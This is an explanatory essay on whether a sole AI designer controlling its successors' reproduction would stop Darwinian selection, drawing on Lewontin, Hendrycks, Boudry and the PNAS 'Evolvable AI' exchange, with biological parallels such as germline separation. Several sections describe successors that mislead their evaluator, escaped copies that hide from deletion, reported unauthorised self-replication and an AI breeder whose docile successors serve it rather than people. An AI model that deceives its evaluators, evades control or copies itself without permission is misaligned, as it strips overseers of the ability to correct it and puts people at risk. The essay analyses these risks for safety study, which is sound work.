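# Would a single AI designer stop natural selection among its successors?

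## What a unified designer is, and what natural selection requires

Natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, is change in a population that happens, without anyone choosing the outcome, because some members leave more descendants than others and pass on the traits that made the difference. Darwin had plants and animals in mind, but others soon applied the idea to machines. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, cites an 1863 article in which the novelist Samuel Butler expected machines to become the masters of the world. The modern worry is that AI systems that copy and modify themselves would, over many generations, become good at getting copied, whatever their makers wanted from them. A *unified designer* might prevent this. It is one AI, or a set of AI copies acting as one agent, that has no rival and alone decides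 which new AI systems get built, copied and deleted. Its successors, which are the systems it builds, trains or modifies, including any replacement for itself, cannot multiply without its permission.

Suppose such a designer wants a better version of itself. It trains 100 candidate successors, each with slightly different training data or settings. It gives them all the same test, keeps the highest scorer and deletes the other 99. Is this Darwinian selection? One variant survived because of a trait it had, which sounds like survival of the fittest. But a single agent chose it on purpose, and no candidate did anything to push another aside.

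### Lewontin's conditions

The answer depends on what natural selection requires, and the list that biologists and philosophers cite most often comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Unequal reproduction.** Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates. In other words they differ in *fitness*, the number of descendants or copies they leave, whatever the reason.
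- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. The heredity condition as worded is too strong. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if tall and short individuals do equally well from then on. So the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later version by Lewontin, which refers simply to offspring resembling their parents. That version also calls the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient", so a designer who removes any one of them stops the process.

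Nothing on the list requires scarcity, genes, random variation, or a particular reason why some variants leave more copies than others. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share rises, although neither takes anything from the other. So a designer with no rivals and all the computing power it needs does not escape selection merely because its successors have nothing to compete for. Inheritance can happen through any channel, including culture, so a successor that learns from its predecessor's writings can inherit in the relevant sense. Godfrey-Smith allows that variation may be directed, even towards what is useful, though selection then explains less of the result. The difference in copies can result from a breeder's decision as well as from a drought.

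A single round with 100 candidates does not quite meet these conditions. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, which he calls *culling*, where individuals of one type die of disease at a higher rate than individuals of another, so the mix changes although none of them reproduce. Definitions of evolution by natural selection differ on whether culling qualifies. Under Lewontin's 1970 definition, differences in survival alone can count as differences in fitness, while his later definition uses numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith largely agrees with those who treat culling as part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it.

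All three conditions hold once the designer uses the survivor as the starting point for another hundred candidates. The new candidates will resemble the survivor more than they resemble the deleted 99, and one variant will have left a hundred descendants while the others left none. Repeating this produces a *lineage*, a system together with everything descended from it. How much the lineage changes in each round depends on how widely the candidates vary and how well the test ranks them.

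### What the designer can switch off

A designer with full control over copying could break any of the three conditions.

The designer could make only exact copies. This is easier with software than with cells. Boudry and Friederich cite a raw error rate of about one in 100,000 nucleotides when DNA replicates, before proofreading and repair reduce it at least a hundredfold. A designer can compare every copied file with the original and discard any that differ. With only one type in the population, there is nothing to select among. But identical files can diverge once they run, if the systems go on learning or keep notes, so everything a system might later pass on has to stay identical too.

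A unified designer could block inheritance by building every new system from a master version and never from a system that has been deployed. The successors could still differ and learn, but nothing a system acquired in use would pass to later ones. This is harder than it sounds, because heredity requires little resemblance. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. If the output of earlier systems gets into the training data of later ones, and some systems contribute more of it than others, the designer has left a way for traits to be inherited.

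Or the designer could give every variant the same number of copies, but it would also have to equalise the rates of copying and deletion. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual splits into exactly two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, yet type A grows by a factor of 2 per day and type B by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If there is one of each at the start, after ten days there are 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B.

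All three measures would stop natural selection, but they would also hinder the designer's presumed goal of making better successors. Exact copies never improve. If nothing learned in use can be inherited, each generation has to begin again from the master version. If every variant gets the same number of copies, the worst candidate spreads as widely as the best. A designer that wants better successors has to produce candidates that differ and favour some over others, which restores the conditions it could have removed.

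The designer could avoid this, at least in principle. It could run trials for a while, settle on a result and then make only exact copies of it, which would stop selection for as long as it made no changes. Or it might understand its own workings well enough to write the best successor directly, with no rejected candidates. Human engineers have a little of this foresight, which is why, as Boudry and Friederich note, technology changes in larger steps than organisms do.

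AI developers are currently less able than aircraft designers to predict how a design will turn out. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, describes capabilities emerging from training in ways that were not clear in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A far more capable designer would need fewer trials, but whether it would still need any is an open question.

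### Natural and artificial selection

In *artificial selection*, an agent such as a breeder decides which variants reproduce. Choosing among the 100 candidates over repeated rounds is a clear example.

The distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little within biology. Godfrey-Smith sets it aside, remarking that preference and choice already play a causal part in many cases that biologists call natural. Boudry and Friederich agree that a breeder's selection meets Lewontin's conditions, and they consider what to call it a merely verbal question. They argue, against Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, that a chooser changes which traits are favored. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. An owner may well put down a dog that attacks people, or keep it from breeding, so aggression lowers the dog's fitness.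 Fighting dogs are aggressive because their breeders selected for aggression.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when someone else controls its reproduction, and feral when it regains that control. A unified designer's successors would count as domesticated as long as none could copy itself without permission. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated population can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs are.

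Much then depends on the *selection criterion*, the test or score by which the designer decides which successors to keep. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin remarks that a breeder can act only on external and visible characters, whereas nature can act on every internal organ. He also described "unconscious selection", in which people alter a breed by favouring certain animals without planning to alter it. A designer that ranks its candidates by test score is in much the same position, because it selects for the score but also gets whatever other traits the winner has. Unlike a pigeon breeder, an AI designer may be able to examine its candidates' inner workings, but how much that would help is an empirical question.

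### Three kinds of unity

"Unified" can describe quite different arrangements, and they leave different amounts of room for selection inside the designer itself.

The simplest unified designer is **one running system**, with a single memory and a single set of goals, that makes every decision. It contains no population of agents, so selection can act only on what it builds. Its unity across time is less certain. Sooner or later it will have reason to replace itself, and it must evaluate the replacement, like any other successor, before handing over control.

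**Many copies of one model** is closer to how developers run AI systems now. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Those agents work under human supervision and are not a unified designer, but they give an idea of the scale. Copies of a model start with identical weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), so they don't vary at first. They then work on different tasks and read different things. Some of the resulting differences can last if the copies keep notes that other copies use, or if later training draws on their work. A copy whose notes spread more widely than others' has the kind of advantage Lewontin described. The copies form one agent to the extent that they would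 all pick the same successor, whatever each had been working on.

**A coalition that rests on an agreement** is the weakest form of unified designer. Several AI systems with different goals agree to build successors only by joint decision. Their differences provide variation from the start, and each member would better achieve its own goals if the next generation resembled it. A member could therefore gain by secretly running extra copies of itself. The coalition relies on enforcement to prevent this, so it is a unified designer only while the agreement holds.

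### Removal or relocation

The nearest parallel in nature is an animal's body. Only its germline, the cells that can give rise to the next generation, can leave descendants beyond the body, which also has ways of suppressing cells that multiply when they shouldn't. Lewontin counted both tissue repair and cancer as natural selection among cells. In repair, the fast-dividing cells slow down once the damage is mended, but in cancer that feedback has failed and they crowd out their neighbours.

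One answer to this report's question is that central control removes the evolutionary risk. If the designer decides everything that gets copied, a trait that merely helps a system get itself copied brings no advantage, and selection produces what the designer wants. Boudry and Friederich come close to this view. They expect that an AI improving itself would steer its own evolution by explicit criteria, and they see no reason why this would be blinder than selective breeding by humans, though they also call the idea of such self-modification speculative and poorly understood.

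The other answer is that control moves the risk elsewhere. Selection continues, but the designer's test replaces the environment, and whatever scores well spreads. Repeated rounds can then favour any gap between a successor's score and its real worth to the designer (*evaluator error*). Errors in copying and redesign may also change traits without any selection. The designer's own goals determine the test, and nobody above the designer can correct them, so a gradual change in those goals (*goal drift*) would pass into everything it builds.

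Both answers could be partly right. Control might stop runaway self-copiers without fixing a bad test. The disagreement is mostly about how large the designer's errors are and whether they cancel out or add up over many generations.

### How far AI systems build AI in 2026

No unified designer exists, and no AI system has yet achieved what the industry calls *recursive self-improvement*, which is designing its own successor without people. But AI already does much of the work. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By August, Raj reports, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not working fully autonomously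 in any of the areas that the company measured.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion after spending about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising, and that staff attribute the speed-up mainly to AI assistance rather than to AI working alone. Outsiders cannot check much of this because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request.

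People still set the selection criterion, for the most part. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents devised and ran every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

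Judgement about what to try next is also starting to shift from researchers to AI models. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone on a detour and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64%.

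## Arguments over whether control of reproduction ends Darwinian selection

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for putting one power in charge of how humanity's descendants evolve, whether they are biological or digital. He warned that evolution will not necessarily lead to anything good, even if it keeps producing complex and intelligent things. In one scenario, software minds hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because that is more efficient, until nobody conscious remains. In another, play, art and idle conversation die out because those who only work multiply faster.

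If evolution is heading toward an outcome like that, individuals cannot stop it by opting out, because those who keep competing leave more descendants. An agreement among most people fails for the same reason. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could change evolution's direction. A world government would count, and so would a superintelligent machine without rivals.

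The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that a singleton is necessary, not that it is sufficient, since a power that can steer evolution may still steer it badly. Selection also continues under Bostrom's remedy. The singleton changes the *fitness function*, the rule that links traits to numbers of descendants, for instance by taxing some ways of life and subsidising others, and whatever does well under the new rule spreads. All three of Lewontin's conditions still hold, and the outcome depends on how well the singleton writes the rule.

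### Selfishness through competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made a similar case about AI systems and described how undesirable traits would spread among them. In later teaching slides, Hendrycks (2024) set out the argument in three steps:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may come to dominate how AI develops.
3. Future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

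A system is "selfish" here if it does what keeps it running and gets it copied, with little regard for people, whether or not it feels anything. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught, the two agents will act alike on most days. Occasionally, though, the second agent can profit from a crime that nobody will detect, while the first cannot. Over time the second company does better, others copy its agent, and the looser rule spreads although hardly anyone wanted it to. Hendrycks adds that this could happen fast, because the pace depends on the number of generations, and AI systems might go through millions of them in a human lifetime.

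The second step depends on there being several developers. Hendrycks argues that if some build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. This argument no longer works if there is only one developer. Hendrycks's own optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, comes close to that situation. A fictional laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop an alternative. The intentions of its trustworthy researchers then shape most or all such systems. A designer without rivals can also take longer over each successor, for example by spending a year checking it, without anyone overtaking it.

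Hendrycks proposes that a group of cooperating AI systems watch for defectors and restrain them, a remedy that does not depend on one benevolent monopolist. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after the sovereign that Thomas Hobbes thought people needed to keep the peace. Hendrycks warns that this fails if one agent is more powerful than all the rest, since they could no longer restrain it. A unified designer is by definition such an agent. It would end the competition that Hendrycks fears, but also the balance of power that he relies on to restrain the enforcers.

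He has another worry that doesn't depend on competition between companies. An agent with a large goal splits it into parts and delegates them, and whoever receives a part may come to pursue it for its own sake. For example, a department that a company creates to serve its customers can end up defending its own budget. The same could happen inside a unified designer that delegates to subordinate systems, particularly if it judges each system by how well it does a narrow task.

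### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. The narrow sense covers only blind selection, where nobody picks the winners. Hendrycks needs one sense that makes both of his claims true, but the claim that natural selection governs AI development is plausible in the broad sense, while the claim that it produces selfishness is plausible in the narrow one.

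Their own argument goes roughly like this:

1. Blind selection favours selfishness because staying alive and gathering resources increase the number of descendants in almost any environment.
2. When an intelligent agent controls reproduction, the number of descendants depends on what that agent wants, which may be docility.
3. People control which AI systems get built, released and copied.
4. So, while that control lasts, there is no reason to expect selfish AI by default.

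They cite Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) to argue that the difference between blind and controlled selection is more than a matter of words. Godfrey-Smith treats Lewontin's conditions as a minimum, which populations can meet in more or less typical ways. He places populations in a space with several dimensions, where paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution lie in one region and marginal cases lie further out. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they copy themselves but have no source of mutations. Empires are marginal because some grow at the expense of others without clearly reproducing.

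One dimension is the smoothness of the *fitness landscape*. If similar variants have similar fitness, a population can improve by small steps, as if walking up a gentle slope. If a slight change can ruin a good design, small steps often lead nowhere. Boudry and Friederich add two dimensions that matter for technology. The first is whether traits pass only from parent to offspring or also sideways between lineages, as when one company borrows another's idea. The second is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Applied to a unified designer, the dimensions come out like this:

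| Dimension | Paradigm Darwinian population | Successors of a unified designer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with some mutations | Exact for files, with deliberate changes between versions |
| Reproduction | Specialised cells do it | Only variants that the designer picks leave descendants |
| Fitness landscape | Fairly smooth | Varies with the test, and a redesign can jump across it |
| Source of success | The individual's own traits | Traits that affect the score, plus evaluator error |
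| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From any earlier system whose parts or lessons the designer reuses |
| Direction | None | The designer plans changes and chooses the survivors |

Sideways inheritance and large redesigns make the process less Darwinian. If the designer can copy a useful trait from any lineage into all the others, a lineage's traits no longer survive or disappear together. But accurate copying and specialised reproduction are features of the paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and a unified designer would have more of both than most animals. So the claim that control makes evolution less Darwinian rests mainly on direction, which Boudry and Friederich call the most important dimension.

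According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, human control of reproduction became the defining criterion of domestication in the second half of the nineteenth century, and many modern definitions keep it. Control comes in degrees. Boudry and Friederich mention that people often regard house cats as incompletely domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Once a population goes feral, blind selection takes over again, but in animals this can be reversed. *What do we owe feral animals?* explains that people sometimes tame feral cats or horses, whose offspring grow up as ordinary domestic animals. An AI system that could hide and copy itself across the internet might be much harder to bring back under human control.

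### What a breeder cannot see

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system aware that it is under selection might work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. They answer that this begs the question, since a system with a reason to protect itself by pretending must already be selfish. They add that for deception to evolve through Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

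The first answer works against a system that plans to deceive, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour that no system planned. Suppose a quirk of training makes a candidate report slightly better results than it achieved. The candidate isn't trying to mislead anyone, but it scores higher, so the designer keeps it and builds the next hundred candidates from it. Harris (2026) showed in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that if deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both deception and ability.

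The second answer depends on how often the designer catches the deception. In the tournament with 100 candidates, an average candidate has a 1% chance of winning. Suppose misleading reports raise this to 3%, but the designer deletes every candidate it catches. If it catches half of them, a misleading candidate still has a 1.5% chance and does better than an honest one. The designer has to catch more than two thirds for honest candidates to do better. Boudry and Friederich are right that selection against deception can work, but control over copying does not guarantee that the designer will catch enough deceptive candidates.

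Modern AI systems are hard to understand even for the people who train them, and some would say that this makes their selection blind after all. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history, breeders knew that offspring take after their parents, but not how. Things sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again, but the breeders' ignorance and mistakes did not make crops selfish.

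The potato example supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. Breeding without understanding did not create a drive to dominate, but it did produce dangerous traits that the breeder had not sought. People also discover a poisonous potato fairly soon, because someone eats it and falls ill. A fault in an AI system might appear only in rare circumstances or once the system has enough power for the fault to matter.

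### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels continued the argument in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They use the term for AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and they distinguish two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment while control erodes, and even very simple systems then tend to develop cheating, parasitism and deception. For example, in Tierra, a computer world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

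This is close to the contrast between domesticated and feral, but the three authors give two main reasons for trusting breeding much less than Boudry and Friederich do.

The first concerns the traits that breeders select. Breeding animals for fur colour or milk taste doesn't make them harder to control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that has kept humans in charge of other species. This contrast is too sharp, because many breeders have selected for controllability itself. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals easier to control. A designer could likewise select for successors that are both capable and controllable. This would be harder if more of one meant less of the other, or if the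 designer could measure capability much better than controllability.

The second reason is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. When farmers spray a field, the insects that tolerate the spray survive and produce the next generation. Similarly, a system that deletes most unauthorised copies leaves the copies that hide best to multiply. The authors therefore want central human control over AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

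Control may not have to be perfect to work. Suppose an escaped system makes ten copies of itself each round, and the designer finds and deletes 95% of them. On average half a copy survives, so the line halves each round and soon dies out. But if a variant hides better and the designer catches only 80% of its copies, two survive, and the line doubles each round, reaching about a thousand copies after ten rounds. Imperfect control therefore works as long as every variant likely to arise leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average. The margin can be small, though, and each escape is another chance for a variant that hides better to appear.

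#### Boudry's letter and the reply

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". Quillette published a longer version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in May 2026. It begins with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in two and finds that both halves keep fetching water. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, so the dispute is over how near it is.

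The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that repeatedly picks an AI coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends largely on its score on two sets of coding problems, which people chose. By that standard, it is a breeder scenario, however little people intervene once it starts.

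Boudry also denies that greater ability brings a wish to dominate. He notes that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, so getting better at chess gives it no new way to affect who controls it. An AI agent that writes software and runs other agents could gain such ways as it improves. Boudry is right that ability alone does not supply a motive, but selection does not need one. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without being intelligent.

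In their July response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) accept that developers now act as breeders but maintain that breeding can go wrong. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", or based on outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out.

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator needs about three million independent trials without a single failure. If the system then makes a billion decisions, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean about a thousand failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, an assumption that may fail if the system can tell the two apart. Central control over copying does not reduce the number of trials needed. It may make an undetected fault more harmful, since a designer that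 makes many copies of one successor gives them all any hidden fault it has.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt and copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but it gives a system one of the things it would need to leave the breeder's control.

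Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that testing may have to rely on outward behaviour, but adds that this was true of all breeding until recently. He is more reluctant to call the behaviour of current models deception. He argues that a deceiver in biology gains something by deceiving, even without conscious intention. A moth with misleading wing patterns, for example, survives to lay more eggs. A language model gains no such benefit once it is in use, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

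Boudry's argument may hold for chatbots, but it does not carry over to the successors of a unified designer, because whether they have descendants depends directly on what an evaluator believes about them. So by his own test, a candidate has something to gain from misleading the evaluator. His picture of AI systems that wait until someone asks them something also fits chatbots better than the tens of thousands of agents that Raj found at work inside Anthropic, although people assign those agents' work too.

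The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. He expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice, and start an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want regulation before any of this happens.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, raised a practical problem with the whole debate, which is that nobody has said how to tell when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. They propose checking five things:

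- whether a system can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass on
- what produces variation, such as rewriting or further training
- what rewards some variants over others
- what the system can reach, from web browsers to cloud computers and robots.

A unified designer removes the first by definition, as long as its control holds. It would probably keep the next three, because it needs them to improve its successors, and it would have to grant those successors some of the fifth for them to be useful. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records and to issue variants with signatures that can be revoked. A single designer could do this far more easily than competing companies could in a world where anyone can download and alter an open model.

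### When the breeder is an AI

Everyone in the PNAS exchange assumes that the breeder is human. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask for control that is central, complete and human, and a unified AI designer's control would be central and complete but not human. Boudry and Friederich look beyond human breeders and ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a bumbling, blind process when it could design its successors itself. That is a fair reason to doubt that blind selection would return, but we can't infer from it what the successors would be like, because that depends on what the designer wants from them.

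There are some grounds for optimism when the breeder is human. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers preferred safe airlines and regulators and courts punished unsafe ones. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. These pressures all came from outside the airlines. A unified AI designer has no customers who can go elsewhere, and it answers to regulators and courts only if it chooses to or if people still have the power to make it.

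A single designer also loses the benefit of many breeders with different tastes. In defending decentralised breeding, Boudry observes that dog breeders have taken their lineages in many directions, which makes it less likely that all the lineages end up with the same bad trait. A single designer with one selection criterion pushes every lineage in the same direction, and if that criterion is flawed, no other breeder is using a better one.

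The domestication argument depends mostly on docility, which is always docility towards someone in particular. Breeders made the foxhound obedient to the huntsman and dangerous to the fox without losing control of it. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about military AI, which would be domesticated in their sense however lethal it was. If an AI does the breeding, the successors become docile towards that AI, and people may be in the fox's position, or may be harmed only because they are in the way. Boudry and Friederich remark that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals, and that the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. Few of those decisions involved any wish to harm the animals.

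According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which sides with Boudry and Friederich, developers select AI to be useful and submissive, so nobody need fear that it will try to dominate humanity. The danger is sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with whatever its user believes. Some users have become paranoid or psychotic, and some have killed themselves, after a chatbot encouraged their thinking. An AI designer that selects its successors for agreeableness could be misled in the same way. Successors that report what it wants to hear would score well and tell it little about their faults, including any change in the goals it meant them to keep.

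Whether docile successors are safe for people thus depends on the designer's goals and on whether it remains a single agent. If the designer cares about people and can measure what it cares about, its control over copying benefits them. If it is indifferent to people, docility increases the danger, because the designer would have selected against successors that might refuse a harmful order out of concern for people.

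## Observations of organisms that stop their cells from competing

Animals have long had to control reproduction among their own cells. A large animal has trillions of cells, which vary because of copying errors in their DNA, pass those errors on when they divide, and divide at different rates. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection therefore hold inside the body, yet most animals breed before any line of cells does them serious harm.

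A unified designer could do something fairly similar to four of the mechanisms that stop an organism's cells from competing. Animals set their reproductive cells apart from the rest, start each body from one cell, destroy cells that multiply when they shouldn't, and give each gene an equal chance of reaching the offspring. Biologists have also observed how each mechanism fails. They call a cell or gene *selfish*, or a *cheater*, if it gains copies at the expense of the group, but neither word implies intention.

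### Separating the germline from the soma

*Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* summarises the biologist August Weismann's 1889 proposal that animals have two kinds of cell. Only the germline passes genes to the next generation. The soma, which is all the other cells, keeps the animal alive. A mutation that causes cancer in someone's lung is in the soma, so children conceived later do not inherit it.

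Some animals separate their germline from their other body cells very early. According to *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022), the roundworm *C. elegans* does so after four cell divisions, and humans several weeks after fertilisation. If experimenters remove the germline's precursor cells from an eight-cell worm embryo, the worm develops normally but its gonads contain no eggs or sperm.

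Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that early separation of germ cells from body cells evolved because it stops cell lineages from competing to become eggs and sperm. In an embryo whose cells can still become either kind, a mutation may make one cell's descendants more likely to turn into eggs or sperm and less likely to do the body's work. More than the usual share of offspring then inherit the mutation, so it can spread even if it weakens the animals that carry it. If the embryo has already set its germ cells aside, a body cell with the same mutation may multiply, but all its descendants die with the animal. Timing matters because every division is another chance for a copying error, and an embryo that has 16 cells after four rounds of division has about a million after twenty.

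Some insects impose a similar split on other organisms, which makes them a closer parallel to a designer and its successors. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) describes insects that carry helpful microbes and pass them on through their eggs. In many of these insects, only a small group of microbes from one part of the body gets into the eggs. The others can spread their genes only by helping the host reproduce, because the host's eggs carry their relatives.

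A designer could do the equivalent by building every working system from a master version. If a working system then picked up a bad habit and passed it to others through shared notes, retiring those systems would eliminate the habit, as long as nothing they had learned got back into the master version.

Many organisms manage without early separation. A tree's flowers grow from stem cells at the tips of its shoots, so a mutation that arises in a branch can reach the seeds, as *Genetic diversity within a tree and alternative indexes for different evolutionary effects* explains. Sponges, the freshwater polyp *Hydra* and planarian flatworms have stem cells that go on producing both germ cells and body cells throughout adult life. Howe and colleagues count only a few animal groups with strict early separation, including vertebrates, molluscs and the group that contains insects and roundworms.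 Even so, they find that open conflict among cells appears to be rare. Plants have a partial substitute, which is to keep down the number of cell divisions in the tissue that forms their flowers, according to *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*

It is also uncertain whether early separation evolved for the reason Buss gave. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Those that separate their germline early have more types of cell, after allowing for the number of cells, though most of this pattern comes from the animals. They could not tell whether less conflict was the cause, since early separation may also leave the remaining cells freer to specialise. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* proposes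 instead that the main benefit was protection against mutations in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Whatever the reason it evolved, nobody disputes that early separation prevents a body cell's mutations from passing to offspring, which is the only effect a designer needs.

#### Selection inside the testis

Separation does not stop germ cells from competing with one another. Sperm come from stem cells that keep dividing throughout a man's adult life. On average, a division yields one stem cell and one cell that goes on to produce sperm, which keeps the number of stem cells steady. *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations* describes mutations that appear to make a stem cell divide into two stem cells slightly more often. Even a tiny increase can add up. If a mutant stem cell and its descendants leave an average of 1.01 stem cells per division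 instead of 1, and divide 20 times a year, there will be about 50 of them after 20 years and almost 400 after 30.

Geneticists call this *selfish spermatogonial selection*, after the stem cells involved, the spermatogonia. In *Cellular correlates of selfish spermatogonial selection*, Maher, Rajpert-De Meyts and colleagues (2016) note that most mutations from fathers increase roughly linearly with the father's age, while this small group rises more steeply. According to *Selfish Spermatogonial Selection*, the evidence is strongest for five genes, and for some of them researchers have measured the mutations directly in sperm and found more in older donors.

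Some mutations strengthen growth signals, which helps a stem cell in the testis multiply but disrupts fetal development. The resulting disorders include achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, and Apert syndrome, in which the bones of the skull fuse too early. Both are more common than they would be at ordinary mutation rates, and *Selfish mutations dysregulating RAS-MAPK signaling are pervasive in aged human testes* (Maher, Ralph and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to selection in the testis.

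The harm to any one family is limited. *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* puts the risk that the parents of an affected child will have another below 0.1%. It also describes an extreme case, a 90-year-old man with a badly shrunken testis whose remaining sperm stem cells all carried the same mutation, which is lethal in offspring. Mutations that severe rarely last several generations. According to *Advanced paternal age effects in neurodevelopmental disorders*, Goriely and colleagues suggested that mutations with a smaller advantage in the testis and milder effects on children could persist longer.

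Competition among cells can also be good for the body. In fruit flies, healthier cells divide and replace weaker neighbours as the animal develops. Howe and colleagues call this competition without conflict, because the cells share the same genes and those genes benefit when healthier cells replace weaker ones. A designer's tournaments among candidates are supposed to work the same way. Competition goes wrong in the testis because the cells that multiply fastest are not the ones that produce the healthiest children.

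For a designer, the equivalent of the germline is the process that produces its replacement. If many copies of the designer wrote training material for the next version, and the designer reused the material that other copies cited most, a copy that was better at getting cited would contribute more than its share, whether or not its material improved the next version. Keeping the working systems separate from this process would not help, because the copies would be competing within it.

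### Growth from a single cell

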